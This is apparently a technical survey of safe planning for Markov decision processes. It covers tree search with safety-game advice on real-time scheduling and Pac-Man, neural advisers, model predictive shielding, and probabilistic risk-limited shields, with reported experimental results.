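Chakraborty's thesis reports the same costs as the paper. It adds that the search used a terminal reward, which estimates the cost of soft jobs still waiting at the horizon. The estimate is based on whether each soft task's current job could finish on time if all hard jobs and all higher-cost soft jobs went first.

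Advice lowered the cost of the search in every system with hard tasks. With two hard and five soft tasks, the game's advice cut the cost from 3.44 to 1.93, or by 44%. Earliest deadline first, which doesn't require solving a game, cut it to 2.14, or 86% of that reduction. In the four largest systems, the costs under the two kinds of advice differed by at most about 11%. The gap was wider in some small systems. With two hard tasks and one soft task, the search reached the optimal cost of zero with the game's advice and a cost of 0.2 with earliest deadline first.

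Safe choices were sometimes far from optimal. With one hard and three soft tasks, the search with the game's advice had a cost of 0.45, about 60% more than the optimum of 0.28. The convergence theorem concerns very long searches, and 500 nodes are evidently too few to come close to the optimum here. Nobody knows how far the search was from the optimum in the larger systems.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues conclude that tree search is consistently better than deep Q-learning, especially in large systems, but the table shows a few exceptions among the small ones. With one hard and two soft tasks, shielded Q-learning had lower costs than tree search under both kinds of advice (0.11 against 0.14 with the game, and 0.22 against 0.28 with earliest deadline first). With one hard and three soft tasks, it was slightly better under earliest deadline first, at 0.47 against 0.49. Over 600 ticks, a gap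 of 0.02 adds up to a cost of 12, little more than the cost of 10 for one late job in the small example. The study gives no margins of error, so such gaps may be due to chance.

The gap was much wider in the large systems. With two hard and ten soft tasks, the search with the game's advice had a cost of 0.03, compared with 1.42 for the learning agent with the corresponding shield. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues explain that the search examines many possible futures of the current state, while the agent has to learn a strategy for the whole system from the single history it observes.

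The search ran about 50,000 simulations for each decision, while the agent trained for 10,000 steps in total. Longer training was reported only for the system with ten soft tasks, where the agent's cost was still far above the search's after several million steps.

### Penalties compared with pruning

Without a shield, the learning agent missed hard deadlines in six of the eight systems that had them, despite the very high penalty for doing so. The search without advice missed none in its 600 ticks, but this does not guarantee that it would miss none in other runs. Its soft jobs also had a much higher cost than with advice.

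In principle, a large enough penalty makes every optimal schedule safe, but such a schedule is hard to find from a limited number of samples. In the small example with one hard and one soft job, a simulation that picks uniformly among the waiting jobs and idling misses the hard deadline with probability 0.42 in each round of three ticks. Only about 0.4% of simulations over 30 ticks avoid a miss. The penalty dominates nearly all the results, so the average is little help in deciding which soft jobs to run. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues apply advice to simulations as well as to selection, so the restricted search uses its simulations to compare soft costs. This probably accounts for much of the difference between the columns.

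An experiment in an earlier version of the study tested whether a shield can make up for unsafe training. One agent trained with the shield. Another trained with a penalty about 1,000 times that for a late soft job, and received the shield only after training. The shield then replaced each unsafe choice with a random safe one. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues found that both agents approached the optimum in a system with one hard task. With two hard tasks and one soft task, only the agent trained with the shield did. Both were safe once shielded, but the second agent's value estimates did not reflect the shield, as in the two-depot example.

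### Minutes for a single tick

Each decision of the tree search took one to four minutes in Python on an ordinary laptop, so a run of 600 ticks takes 10 to 40 hours. The simulated system waits for the planner, but a real processor would miss its deadlines long before the planner made its first decision. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues expect that optimized code and parallel computing could make the search much faster.

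Solving the game in advance removes only the part of this delay spent finding the safe actions. A scheduler in real use also has to count its own computing time against the deadlines. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* does this by counting a worst-case time for every scheduling decision, including the time to certify it.

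## Advice computed during planning: Pac-Man

AbsSynthe could solve the scheduling game before planning began because the game leaves out the soft tasks. When a game is too large for this, a planner can compute the allowed actions during planning, for only its current state and the next few steps. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tried this on Pac-Man, and Chakraborty later repeated the experiment with a different safety check.

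### The maze as an MDP

Pac-Man moves through a maze one cell at a time, eating food pills, while four ghosts move through the same corridors. He wins when he has eaten all 25 pills and loses if he touches a ghost. A game that reaches 300 steps is a draw. Each step subtracts one point from the score, each pill adds 10, a win adds 500 and a loss subtracts 500.

A state consists of the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, each ghost's last move, and the remaining pills. The last moves matter because ghosts cannot reverse. The small grid is 9 by 21 cells, and the large one, the classical grid, is 27 by 28.

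The experiments used two kinds of ghost. A random ghost picks any legal move with equal probability. With probability 0.9, a directional ghost takes the legal move that brings it closest to Pac-Man, and otherwise it picks a legal move at random. Both kinds can therefore make the same moves in every state, so they give the same safety game, although directional ghosts are much more dangerous.

### One formula for each action

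Suppose the planner wants to know whether an action a₀ is safe for the next h steps. It is safe if this formula is true:

∀s₁ ∃a₁ ∀s₂ ∃a₂ … ∀s_h : no state on the path s₀a₀s₁a₁…s_h is bad

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Each state s_k ranges over the possible outcomes of the previous action. So however the ghosts respond to a₀, Pac-Man must have a next move, and however they respond to that move, he must have another, and so on for h steps. The order of the symbols matters because Pac-Man sees where the ghosts have gone before he chooses his next move.

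A program can check this formula once true-or-false variables represent the positions and moves at each step. The formula encodes the rules of the game, for instance that moving left puts Pac-Man one cell to the left. It also encodes the advice that Pac-Man and a ghost never share a cell.

The planner runs a solver for quantified Boolean formulas on each action at a node and keeps the actions for which the formula is true. It needs a solver that can handle "for every" as well as "there is". An ordinary satisfiability solver looks for only one set of values that makes a formula true, so here it would find a path on which the ghosts happen to turn away.

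Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that these are the actions of the most general strategy for h steps. The deletion method finds the same actions but works on all states at once, whereas the solver starts from a single state and needs to examine only the states that Pac-Man can reach within h steps.

The drawback is that the solver must repeat this work for every new state, and the work can grow very quickly with h. At a crossing, Pac-Man has four moves and each of the four ghosts has three, which gives up to 4 × 3⁴ = 324 continuations per step, or up to 34 million over three steps and about 10²⁵ over ten. Most cells are not crossings, and a solver does not list the continuations one by one, but Busatto-Gaston and colleagues still had to limit the safety check to three steps, while the search looked ten steps ahead.

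### Leaving out food and distant ghosts

A safety check can ignore food, which affects the score but not how the ghosts move or whether one of them touches Pac-Man. It can therefore treat all states with the same agents in the same places as one state.

Chakraborty justifies this with bisimulation, a standard idea. Two states can be merged if Pac-Man has lost in both or in neither, and if each action has the same probability of leading from either state to any given merged group. States that differ only in their food meet these conditions. Chakraborty proves that a strategy for the smaller model keeps Pac-Man safe with the same probability in the full game.

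*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2023) reports that leaving out the food reduces the model of the small grid from about 10¹⁶ states to 10⁷. Exact tools can typically handle up to about 10⁸ states.

The check can also ignore ghosts that are too far away to affect its result. Pac-Man and a ghost each move one cell per step, so they can come at most six cells closer in three steps. A three-step check can therefore leave out any ghost more than six cells away along the corridors.

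Designers of shields for learning agents use the same method. According to *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielding scales because they compute the shield on only the part of the model that matters for safety.

### When the check is too short

A three-step check guarantees that Pac-Man is safe for three steps, but he may already be unable to avoid being caught by the fifth. Suppose he is in the middle of a corridor without side exits and a ghost is coming from each end, five cells away. The ghosts cannot turn round, so they will catch him within five steps. A move can still pass the check because he can avoid both ghosts for three steps. By the time the check fails, it is already too late for him to escape.

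The delivery robot has the same problem with a two-step check, which allows the short cut but then rejects the only move off the ramp. The robot has to make that move anyway, so each short cut ends in a fall with probability 0.05, as it would without any check. A three-step check forbids the short cut.

When no action passes the safety check, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues lift the restriction and let the search consider every action. This keeps the program running, but it leaves Pac-Man without a safety guarantee in the states where he is in the most danger.

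A one-step check is enough if every state that is not bad has an action whose outcomes are also not bad. The deletion method would then delete nothing in its first round, so an action that is safe for one step leads only to states from which Pac-Man can stay safe forever. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues call this property inductive and note that it holds in Pac-Man with a single ghost if the maze has no dead ends. It fails with several ghosts, which can close in from different sides. It also fails for the delivery robot, because the edge is not a bad state but the only move from it can end in a fall.

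### Plans that end in a safe place

The planner can also make a short check reliable by requiring the plan to end in a set K of states from which the controller is known to be able to stay safe forever, instead of in any state that is not bad. For the delivery robot, K can be just the base, because the robot can keep taking the long way.

With this requirement, two steps are enough to rule out the short cut. After the short cut, the robot may be on the ramp, and one step later it is at the edge instead of the base. The long way meets the requirement because the robot can be at the base after both steps.

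The requirement also ensures that the planner never runs out of actions. If an action passes an h-step check, then whatever its outcome, the controller has a plan that reaches K in the remaining h − 1 steps and can then stay in K for one more step. This gives a new h-step plan that ends in K, so at least one action passes the next check too.

The drawback is that the planner may reject safe actions. For example, a safe delivery that keeps the robot away from the base for five steps would fail the two-step check. An ordinary short check can instead approve a fatal action.

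*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) developed this approach for robots that follow a learned strategy. A second strategy, the backup, tries to bring the robot to a safe resting state. Before each step, a program simulates the learned action and then up to N steps of the backup. If the backup reaches a resting state safely, the robot takes the learned action. Otherwise, it follows the backup. A walking robot can therefore run at any speed from which it could still stop without falling.

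Bastani proves that a robot that starts in one of these safe states stays safe forever. The check simulates only one path, so its computation grows in proportion to N, whereas the computation needed to check all possible plans can grow exponentially. This check can also have a time limit. If time runs out, the program treats the action as unsafe and uses the backup, which does not weaken the guarantee.

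One simulated path is enough only because Bastani assumes that each action has a single possible outcome. In a stochastic system, the plan has to work for every outcome. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to such systems, but its guarantee of recovery is probabilistic.

A backup that only aims for safety can waste a lot of reward, for example by stopping a vehicle in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the backup's action with the first action of a short plan. Much like a tree search with advice, the planner searches for the highest-reward path among those where the backup could still rescue the vehicle from every state. Across 13 benchmarks, the system overrode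 the learned strategy 76% less often than the original method and earned 29% more reward after training. Its safety guarantee also requires actions to have deterministic outcomes.

All these methods depend on knowing a set like K in advance. The method Pflueger and Everett (2025) present in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* needs less prior knowledge, but assumes that a system can never leave a bad state. So if a planner can find a way back from the next state to the current, safe one, the next state cannot be bad. They tested this on 300,000 simulated journeys of ten steps among obstacles. The method was wrong about whether a state was safe 264,064 times with a strict definition of "back", and 27,974 times with a looser one. Every error was a safe state that the method rejected.

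More recent work still starts from a known safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns how the system moves, but assumes that the designer supplies a backup strategy and the set in which that strategy can keep the system. Pac-Man has no obvious safe set because the ghosts can enter any corridor.

### Ranking actions by the chance of survival

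Chakraborty's later version replaces the yes-or-no check with a probability. For each action a in state s, it computes

η_h(s, a) = the highest probability, over all strategies that begin with a, of avoiding bad states for h steps

The advice then allows only the actions with the highest value. Storm, the program that found the exact optima in the scheduling study, computes these values for h = 8 in the model without food.

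An action has a value of 1 exactly when it passes the eight-step game check. If any action passes, the ranking therefore allows the same actions as the game, so the two methods differ only when none passes. Suppose the robot is on the ramp and can leave it by a rope, with a 0.1 probability of falling, or by the edge, with a 0.5 probability. Neither action is safe in the game, so a planner that lifts the restriction could choose either, while the ranking allows only the rope.

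This makes the advice more useful in dangerous states, but the ranking there depends on the model's probabilities as well as the possible outcomes. The advice is also strict. If one action gives a 99.9% chance of survival and another 99.8%, the search excludes the second, however much food it leads to. Chakraborty also describes a looser rule, which allows every action whose value is at least a fixed fraction of the best value.

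Computing the values at every node would take too long, so the planner computes them only at the root of the search tree. As in the two-depot example, the search may then overvalue some moves.

### The 2020 results

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues ran 100 games for each setting. For every move, the search looked ten steps ahead, ran 100 iterations and evaluated each new node with 100 random simulations. A plan's value also included a terminal reward, which was higher when Pac-Man ended closer to food and further from ghosts. Selection advice came from the three-step formula, and simulation advice limited the simulations to paths on which no ghost touches Pac-Man. Human players also played on the small grid and could slow the game down so that reaction speed did not matter.

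The table gives wins, losses and draws in percent, with averages for pills eaten and score.

| Grid and ghosts | Player | Wins | Losses | Draws | Pills | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 4 random | Plain search | 17 | 59 | 24 | 16.65 | −215 |
| | Selection advice | 25 | 54 | 21 | 17.84 | −146 |
| | Simulation advice | 71 | 29 | 0 | 22.11 | 292 |
| | Both | 85 | 15 | 0 | 23.42 | 469 |
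| | Humans | 44 | 56 | 0 | 18.87 | 58 |
| Small, 1 directional and 3 random | Plain search | 11 | 85 | 4 | 14.86 | −340 |
| | Selection advice | 16 | 82 | 2 | 15.25 | −291 |
| | Simulation advice | 27 | 70 | 3 | 17.14 | −147 |
| | Both | 33 | 66 | 1 | 17.84 | −92 |
| | Humans | 24 | 76 | 0 | 15.10 | −166 |
| Large, 4 random | Plain search | 1 | 10 | 89 | 14.85 | −183 |
| | Both | 95 | 5 | 0 | 24.10 | 517 |

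On the small grid, the search with both kinds of advice won more games than the human players in both settings. On the large grid, plain search usually survived but rarely ate all the food within 300 steps, while the search with advice won 95% of its games.

Plain search took about 200 seconds per move on a computing cluster, and computing both kinds of advice roughly tripled that time. When Busatto-Gaston and colleagues gave plain search as much time as the search with advice, its win rate on the small grid with random ghosts rose only from 17% to 26%. A lighter version with fewer iterations and simulations took five seconds per move on an ordinary laptop and still won 76% of its games with both kinds of advice.

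### How much the game contributes

Most of the improvement in 2020 came from the simulations rather than the safety game. Selection advice alone raised the win rate from 17% to 25%, but a gap at least this large would occur in about one comparison in six even if selection advice made no difference. Adding selection advice to simulation advice raised the rate from 71% to 85%, a gap that chance would produce in only about one comparison in sixty.

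As in the scheduling problem, the likely reason is that in random simulations the 500-point penalty for a loss far outweighs the 10 points for a pill. Simulation advice removes the losing paths, so the averages reflect differences in pills eaten.

Chakraborty's rerun on the small grid, with four random ghosts, shows the effect of selection advice more clearly. It used the eight-step ranking at the root and a much smaller search, with 40 iterations and 20 simulations per new node. It produced safe simulations by discarding unsafe ones, which was much faster than the solver-based sampling of 2020 and led to a similar win rate. The rerun also included a player that moves at random, with and without the advice.

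| Player | Wins | Losses | Draws | Pills | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 8 | 87 | 5 | 12.85 | −384 |
| Selection advice | 36 | 25 | 39 | 20.08 | 29 |
| Simulation advice | 55 | 44 | 1 | 19.58 | 154 |
| Both | 90 | 9 | 1 | 24.39 | 512 |
| Random moves | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2.35 | −498 |
| Random moves with selection advice | 5 | 30 | 65 | 15.64 | −216 |

The random player has no other way to avoid ghosts, so its results isolate the effect of the advice. It lost every game without advice and 30% of its games with it. Since each step deducts one point, the scores imply that games lasted about 22 steps on average without advice and 247 with it. The advice helped Pac-Man survive but did not lead him to the food, so 65% of the games with advice were draws.

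Search with selection advice alone had a similar problem, with 39% of its games ending in a draw, though it lost far fewer than plain search (25% against 87%). With both kinds of advice, search won 90% of its games, about the same as the 85% in 2020, and used less than a tenth as many simulations per move.

These results don't show which change made selection advice so much stronger. The rerun looked eight steps ahead instead of three and also ranked the actions in states where no action is safe in the game. The purely game-based advice used only the three-step check and had little effect on its own.

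### Why Pac-Man still loses

If some action passes the three-step check, no ghost can touch Pac-Man on his next move. So every loss under the 2020 selection advice must have come from a state where no action passed and the planner had lifted the restriction. Likewise, every loss in the rerun came from a state where no action had an eight-step survival probability of 1.

Pac-Man can get into such a state by walking into a trap that the check was too short to detect, or because the ghosts have left him without any strategy that guarantees safety. The experiments do not separate these causes, so it is unknown how many losses a longer check would have prevented.

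Replacing one random ghost with a directional one leaves the safety game unchanged, but losses with both kinds of advice rose from 15% to 66%. Random ghosts often wander off before they close a trap, while a ghost that follows Pac-Man seldom does. States outside the winning region count as equally lost in the game in both cases, although Pac-Man's chance of surviving is higher against random ghosts.

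### A neural network as adviser

In the rerun, a move took about 9 seconds without selection advice and 17 seconds with it. Better code could speed up the search itself, but Storm is already optimized, so the extra 8 seconds would be hard to avoid. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a neural network that predicts the survival values in about 3 milliseconds.

The network receives the maze as a stack of seven grids, which show the walls, the food, Pac-Man, and the ghosts moving in each of the four directions. It returns a score for every action. Training worked best when the scores in each state ran from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. This scaling preserves the order of the actions but not how dangerous the state is, since the best action gets a 1 whether its chance of survival is 100% or 50%.

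The choice of training examples turned out to be crucial. States picked at random seldom include the few decisions on which a game depends. Chakraborty and colleagues adapted a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in which the network's own play supplies the examples. Their version repeats these steps:

1. Train the network on the current examples.
2. Let it play 4,000 games of up to 300 steps.
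3. Compute the exact values for the states it visited.
4. Add every state in which the network was off by more than 0.2 for some action.

The network was judged by how well it played, because a network can match its teacher in almost every state and still make one fatal mistake. After the first round, Pac-Man stayed safe for 300 steps in 9% of the network's games. After five rounds the figure was 58%, compared with 70% for the exact values. A network trained on 226,000 random examples, as many as the whole process had collected, kept Pac-Man safe in only 18% of games.

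The selection advice allowed every action whose network score was at least 0.9 times the highest score. All the searches in the next table also used simulation advice.

| Selection advice | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 44 | 9.0 |
| Exact values at the root | 90 | 9 | 17.4 |
| Network at the root | 71 | 29 | 9.6 |
| Network at every node | 87 | 13 | 9.8 |

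The win rate was 71% with the network, compared with 90% with the exact values used in the same place. But the network is fast enough for the search to use at every node, which raised the win rate to 87% and took less than a second of extra time. This fits the two-depot example, in which restricting the whole tree led to the better choice.

The training took 36 hours on 250 processor cores, or 9,000 hours of computing time. It saves 8 seconds per call, so the total time saved matches the training time after about 4 million calls, or some 40,000 games.

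Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the entire search that used neural advice, so that it could choose moves almost instantly without searching. This network won 64% of its games, compared with 55% for the search that used only simulation advice.

### Frozen Lake

Pac-Man is too large for anyone to compute the best strategy, so it is hard to tell how much a network loses by learning from an imperfect teacher. Chakraborty and colleagues studied this in Frozen Lake, a much smaller game that Storm can solve exactly. A robot has to cross a slippery 10-by-10 grid to a target without falling into a hole. It usually moves in the direction it chooses but sometimes slips sideways, with probability 1/12 for each side if both are open.

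They generated 1,000 random grids and played 100 games on each.

| Strategy | Wins (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact optimum from Storm | 93 |
| Network trained on the exact optimum | 81 |
| Tree search | 77 |
| Network trained on tree search | 69 |

The network trained by the exact teacher did better than the tree search, even though the search looked up to 30 steps ahead. Exact solutions are therefore valuable as training data. But each network fell short of its teacher, one by 12 percentage points and the other by 8.

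### The guarantee that the network gives up

With exact values, Pac-Man's next move is certain to be safe for eight steps whenever such a move exists. The network does not guarantee this, because it may give a dangerous action the highest score, and because the 0.9 threshold can allow an action slightly less safe than the best, even when a completely safe one is available.

Testing can only estimate how often this goes wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many simulated games an estimate needs. By this calculation, 738 games are enough to estimate a win rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. No number of games without a loss can prove that the risk is zero. A planner could check the chosen move with the exact method before Pac-Man makes it, but this would bring back some of the delay that the network was meant to remove.

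## When some risk has to be accepted

Zero-risk advice can fail in two ways. The winning region may be empty, which happens if the wind blows the robot onto the ramp on even one in a million trips along the long way. The advice may also forbid almost every action because of tiny probabilities. If the short cut ended on the ramp once in a million trips, each use would carry a risk of one in two million, and the game would still rule it out. A user may then prefer to set a limit above zero on the probability of ever reaching a bad state and let the planner maximize reward within that limit.

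### Limits on single decisions

A simple approach is to compare each action with the safest one available. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, do this for learning agents. Let risk(s, a) be the probability of reaching a bad state if the controller takes action a in state s and then plays as safely as possible. Let best(s) be the lowest such risk among the actions in s. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their "δ-shield" allows a if

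δ · risk(s, a) ≤ best(s)

With δ = 1, only the safest actions are allowed, and with δ = 0, every action is. With δ = 0.2, an action may be up to five times as risky as the safest one. The safest action is always allowed, so the controller always has an action available. On the ramp with the rope, the rope has a risk of 0.1 and the edge has a risk of 0.5, so δ = 0.5 allows only the rope, while δ = 0.2 allows both.

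A factor doesn't help where the lowest risk is zero. At the base, the long way has no risk, so any δ above zero forbids the short cut, just as the game does. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests an additive version, which blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set amount. With a limit of 0.05, the short cut is allowed.

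Jansen and colleagues count only the risk over a limited number of steps, ten in their experiments, because over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often 1. On the windy long way, for instance, the robot is certain to fall eventually whatever it does, so every action would have a risk of 1 and the δ-shield would block nothing.

In Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man tests, a learning agent on a small grid with one ghost won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. On the largest grid, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The researchers explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

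A δ-shield gives a set of allowed actions for every state, so a tree search can use it directly as selection advice. But the shield does not limit the risk of the whole run. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the safety requirement with high probability.

### Small risks add up

For example, an additive shield with an amount of 0.05 lets the robot take the short cut on every visit to the base, because the robot could always take the long way from then on.

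| Short cuts planned | Total probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0975 |
| 3 | 0.143 |
| 14 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.923 |

Suppose the user sets a limit of 0.1 for the whole run. The robot may then take two short cuts but not three. When it returns to the base after the second, it is in the same state as at the start, so whether it may take the short cut again has to depend on its history as well as its current state.

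The limit applies to the risk calculated at the start of the run, so a robot that has survived two short cuts does not get its full allowance back. Those short cuts have used up 0.0975 of the allowance, and the remaining 0.0025 is enough to take a third with a probability of about 5.5%, decided by a random draw. If the robot reset its allowance after every success, it would keep taking the short cut because each one adds a risk of only 0.05 from then on, and its total risk would be 1.

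An online planner easily makes this mistake if it starts every search with a fresh limit of 0.1. Each plan then meets the limit, but the run as a whole exceeds it.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Remembering the history is necessary, but Heck and colleagues prove that it is not enough. They define a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's proposed choice, and returns a choice for the system to execute. A choice can be a random draw between actions. For a risk limit ν, they ask for two properties:

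- Safety: whatever strategy the agent follows, the shielded system reaches a bad state with probability at most ν.
- Permissiveness: if the agent's own strategy already meets the limit, the shield never changes it.

For ν = 0, the classical shield, which applies the most general strategy of the safety game, has both properties. But for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

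The proof uses a small example with ν = 0.5. From the start, the run moves to a left state or a right state, each with probability 0.5. In either state, the agent can choose a safe action, which ends the run well, or a risky action, which always leads to the bad state.

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Risky | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
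| Safe | Risky | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 1 | No |

A shield that blocks the risky action on the left also interferes with the strategy in the second row, which meets the limit, so a permissive shield has to allow that action. By the same argument, it has to allow the risky action on the right. But then the shield never changes the actions of an agent that follows the last row, and that agent reaches the bad state with probability 1, so the shield is not safe.

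For other limits, adding a random first step that sometimes ends the run immediately is enough. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the run can enter the small MDP with probability 0.2 and otherwise end safely.

The total risk is a sum over all branches, but a shield observes only the branch that occurs. On the left branch, the history doesn't include what the agent would have done on the right. This doesn't matter when the limit is zero, because a single risky action breaks the limit regardless of the other branches.

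The result also explains why a planner cannot look up a most general strategy when the limit is above zero. A controller can combine zero-risk strategies freely. In this example, "risky only on the left" and "risky only on the right" each meet the limit, but their combination does not. A planner could check its complete strategy against the limit if it worked one out in advance, but an online planner decides only its next action.

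### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues describe two shields that replace the missing information with an assumption. The optimistic shield treats the agent as if it had chosen the safest actions on every other branch. It keeps a running total, the incurred risk:

Σ Pr(history up to step k) · [ risk of the choice at step k − lowest risk in that state ]

The shield accepts a choice as long as the total, including that choice, is at most ν minus the lowest possible risk at the start. Once a choice would push the total above this limit, the shield permits only the safest actions.

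For the robot with ν = 0.1, the first short cut brings the total to 0.05. If the robot returns through the corridor, its history has a probability of 0.9, so the second short cut adds 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. After another return through the corridor, a third would add 0.0405 and bring the total to 0.1355, so the shield blocks it.

The result is different if the first short cut leads over the ramp and the robot gets back from the edge. This history has a probability of only 0.05. The next short cut adds 0.0025, and it and all later ones together add at most 0.025. The total never exceeds 0.075, so the shield lets the robot keep taking the short cut forever, and the robot is certain to fall eventually. A robot that always proposes the short cut therefore has an overall risk of at least 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.05 = 0.145, well above the limit.

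The optimistic shield never interferes with a strategy that meets the limit, but its safety guarantee is weak. It ensures only that, at any point in a run, some strategy within the limit could have made the same choices so far.

The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on every other branch. It adds up how much of the worst possible risk the agent's choices have ruled out, and permits a risky choice only when this amount is large enough to guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. It always keeps the limit, but it never permits the robot to take a short cut. Even after a thousand trips along the long way, the worst possible continuation still ends in a fall with probability 1, so the cautious trips have ruled out none of that risk.

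Both shields need only a running total and the lowest and highest risk for each state. A tree search could apply either one at every node, because each node is a history. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, however, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as the classical one, and the optimistic shield did no better than the additive shield.

### Saturated shields

A shield is saturated if it stays within the limit but would exceed it by permitting any further strategy. In the small MDP, one saturated shield permits the risky action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. Others split the allowed risk between the two sides, for example by permitting the action with probability at most 0.3 on the left and at most 0.7 on the right.

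Saturated shields exist for every MDP and every limit that some strategy can meet, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and does not show how to construct one. Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step, using a log of the agent's past behavior:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next history and proposed choice from the log.
3. Compute the highest risk that any strategy could reach if the shield also permitted this choice after this history.
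4. Keep the addition if this risk is at most ν, and discard it otherwise.

Every intermediate shield stays within the risk limit. The order of the log matters because choices added early use up risk allowance that more useful choices might need later.

Heck and colleagues prove that running this procedure during operation and updating the shield at every step can be unsafe, even though each individual shield is safe. In the small MDP, suppose chance leads to the left and the agent proposes the risky action. The current shield permits nothing risky, so adding this choice gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, and the updated shield permits it. If chance had led to the right, the same calculation would have permitted the risky action there. The shield therefore never corrects an agent that chooses the risky action on both sides, and that agent's total risk is 1.

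Their solution is to update the shield only between runs. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may permit it from the next run on. For the same reason, a planner has to divide its risk allowance among the possible outcomes before one of them occurs.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power manager for a battery-powered device, and two drone delivery tasks. All four have a strategy with zero risk. The table shows results for an agent that maximizes reward and disregards safety, with a risk limit of 0.2. Each shield's entry gives the resulting risk and then the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. "From log" means a shield built in advance from a million steps of the agent's behavior, and "between runs" means one updated after each run.

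| Task (states) | Risk without shield | Classical | Additive | Between runs | From log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (15) | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 94% | 0.125; 97% |
| Power manager (797) | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% | 0.097; 91% |
| Small drone task (1,859) | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Large drone task (87,000) | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

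The additive shield exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks, where it blocked no actions. In the large drone task it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the constructed shields, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The constructed shields stayed within the limit in every task and were usually far more permissive than the classical shield.

A version that ignored the history was less consistent. For the same agent and limit, it permitted 92% of choices in the power manager, but only 24% in the small drone task and 16% in the large one.

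The constructed shields answered at least 700 queries per second, so a planner could consult them during a search. Their main drawback is the amount of data they need. They also need an exact model of the whole MDP. Updates between runs don't help a system that runs only once, so its planner would have to collect the histories in simulation before the system starts.

### Carrying a safety level along with the state

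The impossibility result assumes that the agent proposes only its next choice. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ask the agent for more information. They attach a number q to each state, the safety level, which is the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still use from there. At the start, q is the overall limit. Along with an action a, the agent has to announce a level q(s′) for each possible next state s′. These levels must satisfy

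Σ P(s, a)(s′) · q(s′) ≤ q and q(s′) ≥ m(s′)

where m(s′) is the lowest achievable risk from s′, or a close upper bound on it. The first condition makes sure that the levels, averaged over the outcomes, do not exceed the current one. The second makes sure that each announced level is achievable. If the agent picks its action by a random draw, the first condition has to hold on average over the draw.

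Suppose the robot starts at the base with q = 0.1. The lowest risk on the ramp is 0.5, so the short cut uses at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 there. This leaves 0.05 for the corridor branch, which has probability 0.9, so the level in the corridor can be at most 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. Back at the base, the robot can take the short cut again, after which the level in the corridor is at most about 0.006. A third short cut would need 0.05, so the robot cannot choose it outright. If the robot reached the ramp with a level of exactly 0.5 and got back from the edge, its level at the base would be 0, and it would have to take the long way from then on.

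In the small MDP, the agent has to announce before the chance step whether it assigns its risk to the left, to the right or partly to each. It can announce levels of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, but not 1 and 1, because their average would exceed 0.5. An agent can still follow any strategy within the limit if it announces suitable levels. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues, whose shields receive no such announcement.

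Two theorems support the method. Every memoryless strategy in the enlarged MDP stays within the overall risk limit, and if m is exact, the best of them earns as much reward as any strategy in the original MDP that stays within the limit. If m is slightly inexact, the loss in reward shrinks to zero as m improves, as long as some strategy has a risk strictly below the limit. The agent has to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety to compute m and check the averages.

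Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained learning agents in the enlarged MDP. One task was a Pac-Man maze with one ghost and a risk limit of 0.01 for up to 1,000 steps. Even without the coins, the safety model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the limit in every task, during and after training. They usually learned a little more slowly than an agent without safety limits, and much more slowly in two tasks where the safe route was hard to find.

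A tree search could also run in the enlarged MDP. After each executed action, the planner would keep the level it had assigned to the resulting state, so the allowance would carry over from one search to the next. But levels can take any value between 0 and 1, so each action has infinitely many versions, and the search could consider only a few of them. It would also need m for every state it visits.

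### Risk budgets in the search tree

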